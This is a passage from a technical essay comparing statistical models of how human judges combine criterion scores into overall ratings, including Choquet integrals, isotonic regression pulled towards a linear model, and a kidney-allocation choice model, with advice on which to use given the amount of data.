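Fitting the weights is straightforward if the scores already share a scale. Once an item's scores are sorted, the formula is linear in the weights, so the analyst can minimise the squared error subject to the constraints on the weights. *A Fuzzy-based Framework to Support Multicriteria Design of Mechatronic Systems* (2020) puts the minimum number of examples at three for three criteria and ten for five, which is far too few in practice. Each rating involves only the sets along its own ordering, so with three criteria, three examples are just enough to involve every set once, but not enough to determine the six weights.

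For yes-or-no judgements, Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Choquistic Regression*, replaced the weighted sum in logistic regression with a Choquet integral:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = b + a\,C(x).$$

*Learning monotone nonlinear models using the Choquet integral* (Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) recommends the integral because the conditions on its weights keep the model isotonic, which is usually harder to do as a model gets more flexible.

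The flexibility still brings a risk of overfitting. With six yes-or-no criteria, 20 different items meet exactly three. A Choquet integral can reproduce any pattern of acceptances and rejections among these items, even a random one, by giving each set of three criteria a weight of 0 or 1. With more than seven items, a weighted sum with a cut-off can't reproduce every possible pattern. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) says more generally that a very complex model learned from a few data points will not give satisfactory results.

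### Isotonic functions pulled towards a line

Kitch and Shah drop the formula and estimate a number for every combination of scores. Written out in full, the penalised fit that they applied to the ICLR reviews looks for an isotonic function $f$ and a linear function $g$ that together minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\big(f(x^{(j)}) - y^{(j)}\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{x}\big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2,$$

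where $N$ is the number of judgements, $y^{(j)}$ is the overall score in judgement $j$, and $K$ is the number of different combinations in the data. The first part averages over judgements, so common combinations count for more. The second part counts every combination equally.

We can see the effect of the penalty by leaving the isotonic condition aside for a moment. For a combination with $n$ judgements and a mean rating of $\bar y$, the best value is

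$$f(x) = \frac{n\,\bar y + k\,g(x)}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\lambda N}{K}.$$

The linear prediction thus counts as $k$ extra judgements. With 10,000 judgements, 64 combinations and $\lambda = 1/8$, $k$ is about 20. The estimate for a combination with 2,000 judgements then depends almost entirely on its own data, while the estimate for one with 20 judgements is about halfway between its data and the linear prediction.

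The procedure tries $\lambda$ values of 0, infinity and every power of two from 1/512 to 256. It chooses one using held-out judgements, then refits the function to all the data.

Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees, both for normally distributed noise and for the function before the final refit. If the judge is linear, the worst-case expected error is at most a constant times that of linear regression, where the constant grows with the logarithm of the number of $\lambda$ values tried. If the judge is merely isotonic and every combination of scores has some chance of occurring, the error is at most of the order of

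$$N^{-1/d}\,(\log N)^{\gamma_d}$$

for $d$ criteria, where $\gamma_d$ depends only on $d$. So the error eventually vanishes for any isotonic judge, which no linear or additive model can promise.

Even without the logarithm, the bound falls slowly. Halving it takes eight times as many judgements with three criteria and 64 times as many with six, whereas halving the error of a linear fit to a linear judge takes only twice as many. With the logarithm included, $\gamma_d$ is 6.5 for three criteria, and the bound rises with $N$ until there are about 300 million judgements, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how many judgements are needed.

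The rate is also too pessimistic for a short form. The guarantee has to hold for rating scales with any number of levels, but the ICLR form has only 64 combinations. Averaging the ratings for each combination gives a mean squared error of about $64\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $N$ is the number of reviews, so doubling the reviews halves the mean squared error. With 10,000 reviews and the noise of the 2024 reviewers, it is 0.008, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.09 rating points.

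Kitch and Shah simulated judges with two criteria scored from 1 to 5, overall scores between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They ran 50 trials at each of ten sample sizes between 50 and 1,000 judgements. When the judge was linear, their method and linear regression had very similar errors, even at 50 judgements. For the weakest-criterion judge, their method had a small advantage at 50 judgements that grew to the thirteenfold gap mentioned earlier at 1,000. The table shows which values of $\lambda$ the procedure chose, averaged over all sample sizes.

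| Simulated judge | $\lambda = 0$ | Between 0 and 1 | 1 or more, but finite | $\lambda = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.2% | 7.3% | 40.2% | 49.3% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 33.5% | 47.0% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Weakest criterion | 46.2% | 39.5% | 12.4% | 1.9% |

For a judge who really was linear, the procedure chose $\lambda = \infty$ only half the time, so the chosen value is a rough guide to the judge's rule. It can also be unstable. Given all 3,850 evaluations of robotic arms, the procedure chose $\lambda = 8$, which is close to a weighted sum, but given just the 3,042 by people with neither kind of expertise, it chose 0. Each choice depends on one random split of the data. Averaging over several splits, which Kitch and Shah allow, should make it more stable.

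They also compared their method with two machine-learning models whose predictions can only rise as each criterion rises. Boosted trees had larger errors than their method for all three kinds of simulated judge. A neural network did about as well as their method for linear and Cobb-Douglas judges but much worse for judges who used the weakest-criterion rule. On the hotel reviews, their method had the lowest error of the three, though the differences may be due to chance. They didn't compare it with an additive model or a pairwise one, so the simulations don't show how much of its advantage over linear regression a simpler model could have achieved.

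An isotonic function has no weights or curves to read, only a value for each combination of inputs. The peer-review function has 64 values, which an analyst can print as four small tables. The hotel function has 15,625, and Kitch and Shah list explaining such a function to non-specialists as an unsolved problem. Pulling the function towards an additive model instead of a linear one might help, because a reader could start from the additive model's curves and look only at the combinations that depart from them. Kitch and Shah say that their techniques can be extended to use other models in place of the linear one.

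### Rules first, then a fixed comparison

Cousins and colleagues fitted a model to choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. The model's curves represent a first step they call *editing*, in which a person simplifies each fact about a patient, for instance by treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some". The person then compares the two patients by a fixed rule, usually the difference between their totals.

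They derive this form from conditions on the probability of choosing one patient over another:

- *Complementarity*: the order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C follows from those of choosing A over B and B over C.
- *Codomain span*: for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability.
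- *Noninteractive compositionality*: if a patient changes in two criteria, the probability of choosing the original over the changed patient follows from the probabilities for each change alone.

Together, these conditions imply that the probability of choosing patient $x$ over patient $y$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) - \sum_i h_i(y_i)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function such as the logistic. Suppose that $\sigma$ is logistic, that someone favours a patient by 3 to 1 over a copy with fewer dependents, and by 4 to 1 over a copy with fewer years to gain. They must then favour the patient by 12 to 1 over a copy with both changes. To allow for the context criteria described earlier, Cousins and colleagues apply the last condition only to changes in the other criteria.

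They describe weak transitivity as weaker than assuming that a single hidden value for each patient determines the choice. That is true of the condition alone, but their theorem shows that adding complementarity and codomain span brings the single value back. (Codomain span can't hold exactly for a finite set of patients, and the first study had only 81 possible profiles.)

A small penalty keeps the curves for different context levels close together, which matters because each person supplied only about 383 usable choices in the first study and 330 in the second. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of earlier models not covered in the section on thresholds and interactions. The weighted sum reached 90%, 89% and 85% accuracy.

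| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift diffusion (evidence builds up over time until it triggers a choice) | 89% | 88% | – |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network as the scoring function | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Ordinary neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Cousins and colleagues | 90% | 90% | 89% |

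On the real choices, neither kind of neural network clearly beat the weighted sum, despite being more flexible. Cousins and colleagues used no context criterion for the simulated judges, so the four-point advantage over the weighted sum in that column must come from the curves. It is not evidence about whether modelling interactions helps. The strongest argument for the model is that people can read its curves and recognise their own rules in them, but Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether users do.

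Because the model compares patients by the difference between two sums, it still can't represent some simple rules. One of the simulated judges counts how many criteria favour each patient and picks the one with more. Take three invented patients with scores of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). The second beats the first on two of the three criteria, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two. These preferences form a cycle, which is impossible if each patient has a single total. The model beat both logistic regression and the ordinary neural network for every simulated judge except the one who counts criteria.

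The sum also leaves out interactions among criteria outside the context. If soundness is the context criterion, the model can represent a veto on soundness exactly, because the curves for contribution and presentation can be flat whenever soundness is too low. For the judge who accepts an item only if it meets all three criteria, using one context criterion raises the share of variance explained from 3/7 to 5/7. The remaining error comes from items that meet the context criterion, because the judge still requires both of the other criteria and the model can only add their effects.

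### Three situations

The table compares the size of each model with how well it fits that same judge. The counts for the Choquet integral include a constant and a multiplier, which match the model's output to the judge's scale, but they don't include any curves.

| Model | Parameters, peer review | Parameters, hotels | Share explained if the judge wants all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 25 | 43% |
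| Additive with one context criterion | 28 | 105 | 71% |
| Free pairwise | 37 | 265 | 86% |
| Choquet integral, pairs only | 7 | 22 | 77% |
| Choquet integral, all sets | 8 | 64 | 100% |
| Isotonic | 64 | 15,625 | 100% |

Suppose first that an analyst has 100 noisy judgements on the hotel form. The free pairwise model and the additive model with a context criterion both have more parameters than there are judgements. Even replacing straight lines with curves may not be worthwhile. Suppose a guest gives one sixth of a point for every criterion that reaches four stars, and scores are spread evenly from one to five. This guest has a threshold on all six criteria, yet straight lines miss the total by a mean squared error of only 0.010. If the noise variance is 0.04, estimating the additive model's 18 extra parameters adds at least 0.007 to the mean squared error, so the curves offer little improvement.

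The isotonic procedure wouldn't help much either. The 100 judgements cover at most 100 of the 15,625 combinations, and for the rest, any finite $\lambda$ gives the midpoint of the range that the isotonic condition allows. Only $\lambda = \infty$ uses the linear prediction there. The sensible choice is a weighted sum with no negative weights. The analyst should also check it against equal weights, since 17 judgements per criterion is close to Dawes's minimum. If the analyst has good reason beforehand to expect a particular threshold or interaction, there are enough judgements to fit one extra term for it.

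With 10,000 judgements on three criteria with four levels each, the simple models lose their advantage. Suppose the judge's score is the lowest of the three, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally common, and the noise variance is again 0.04:

| Model | Approximation error | Sampling error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0276 | below 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| Additive | 0.0224 | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
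| Additive with one context criterion | 0.0102 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Free pairwise | 0.0041 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| One average per combination | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

More judgements would noticeably improve only the last row. The analyst should therefore start with the isotonic function, then look for the simplest model that predicts new judgements almost as well. A Choquet integral would fit this judge exactly with eight parameters, but only because the minimum is one of its special cases.

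Real scores are spread less evenly across combinations. A combination that occurs in one review out of 1,000 appears only ten times in 10,000 reviews. If the reviewers are as noisy as those at ICLR 2024, its average rating has a standard error of 0.35 points. The isotonic condition and the pull towards a simpler model help most with these rare combinations.

The last situation is a known veto. Suppose the instructions tell reviewers to give a 2 to any paper with soundness below 3. The analyst can write that into the model:

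$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } x_1 < 3,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and fit an additive model $g$ to the papers that pass. It needs only eight parameters, two fewer than an additive model of all the papers, and it reproduces the veto reviewer from the first section exactly. An additive model fitted to all of this reviewer's ratings explains 93% of the variance if soundness and contribution are spread evenly from 1 to 4. But it predicts 2.75 for an unsound paper with contribution 4 and 1.25 for one with contribution 1, when both should get a 2.

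If the trade-offs among the papers that pass are not additive, $g$ can be any of the other models. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* models people's choices this way, combining cut-offs with a Choquet integral. *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* (2020) studies a related integral that compares scores with thresholds instead of adding them, which makes it more like a set of if-then rules.

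A written rule doesn't guarantee that reviewers follow it. The analyst can check by looking only at papers with soundness below 3, where contribution and presentation should have no effect on the rating. If reviewers share $g$ but apply different cut-offs, their average is

$$f(x) = 2 + p(x_1)\,\big(g(x) - 2\big),$$

where $p(x_1)$ is the share of reviewers whose cut-off the paper reaches. This replaces the single jump with a rising curve, at the cost of a few more parameters.
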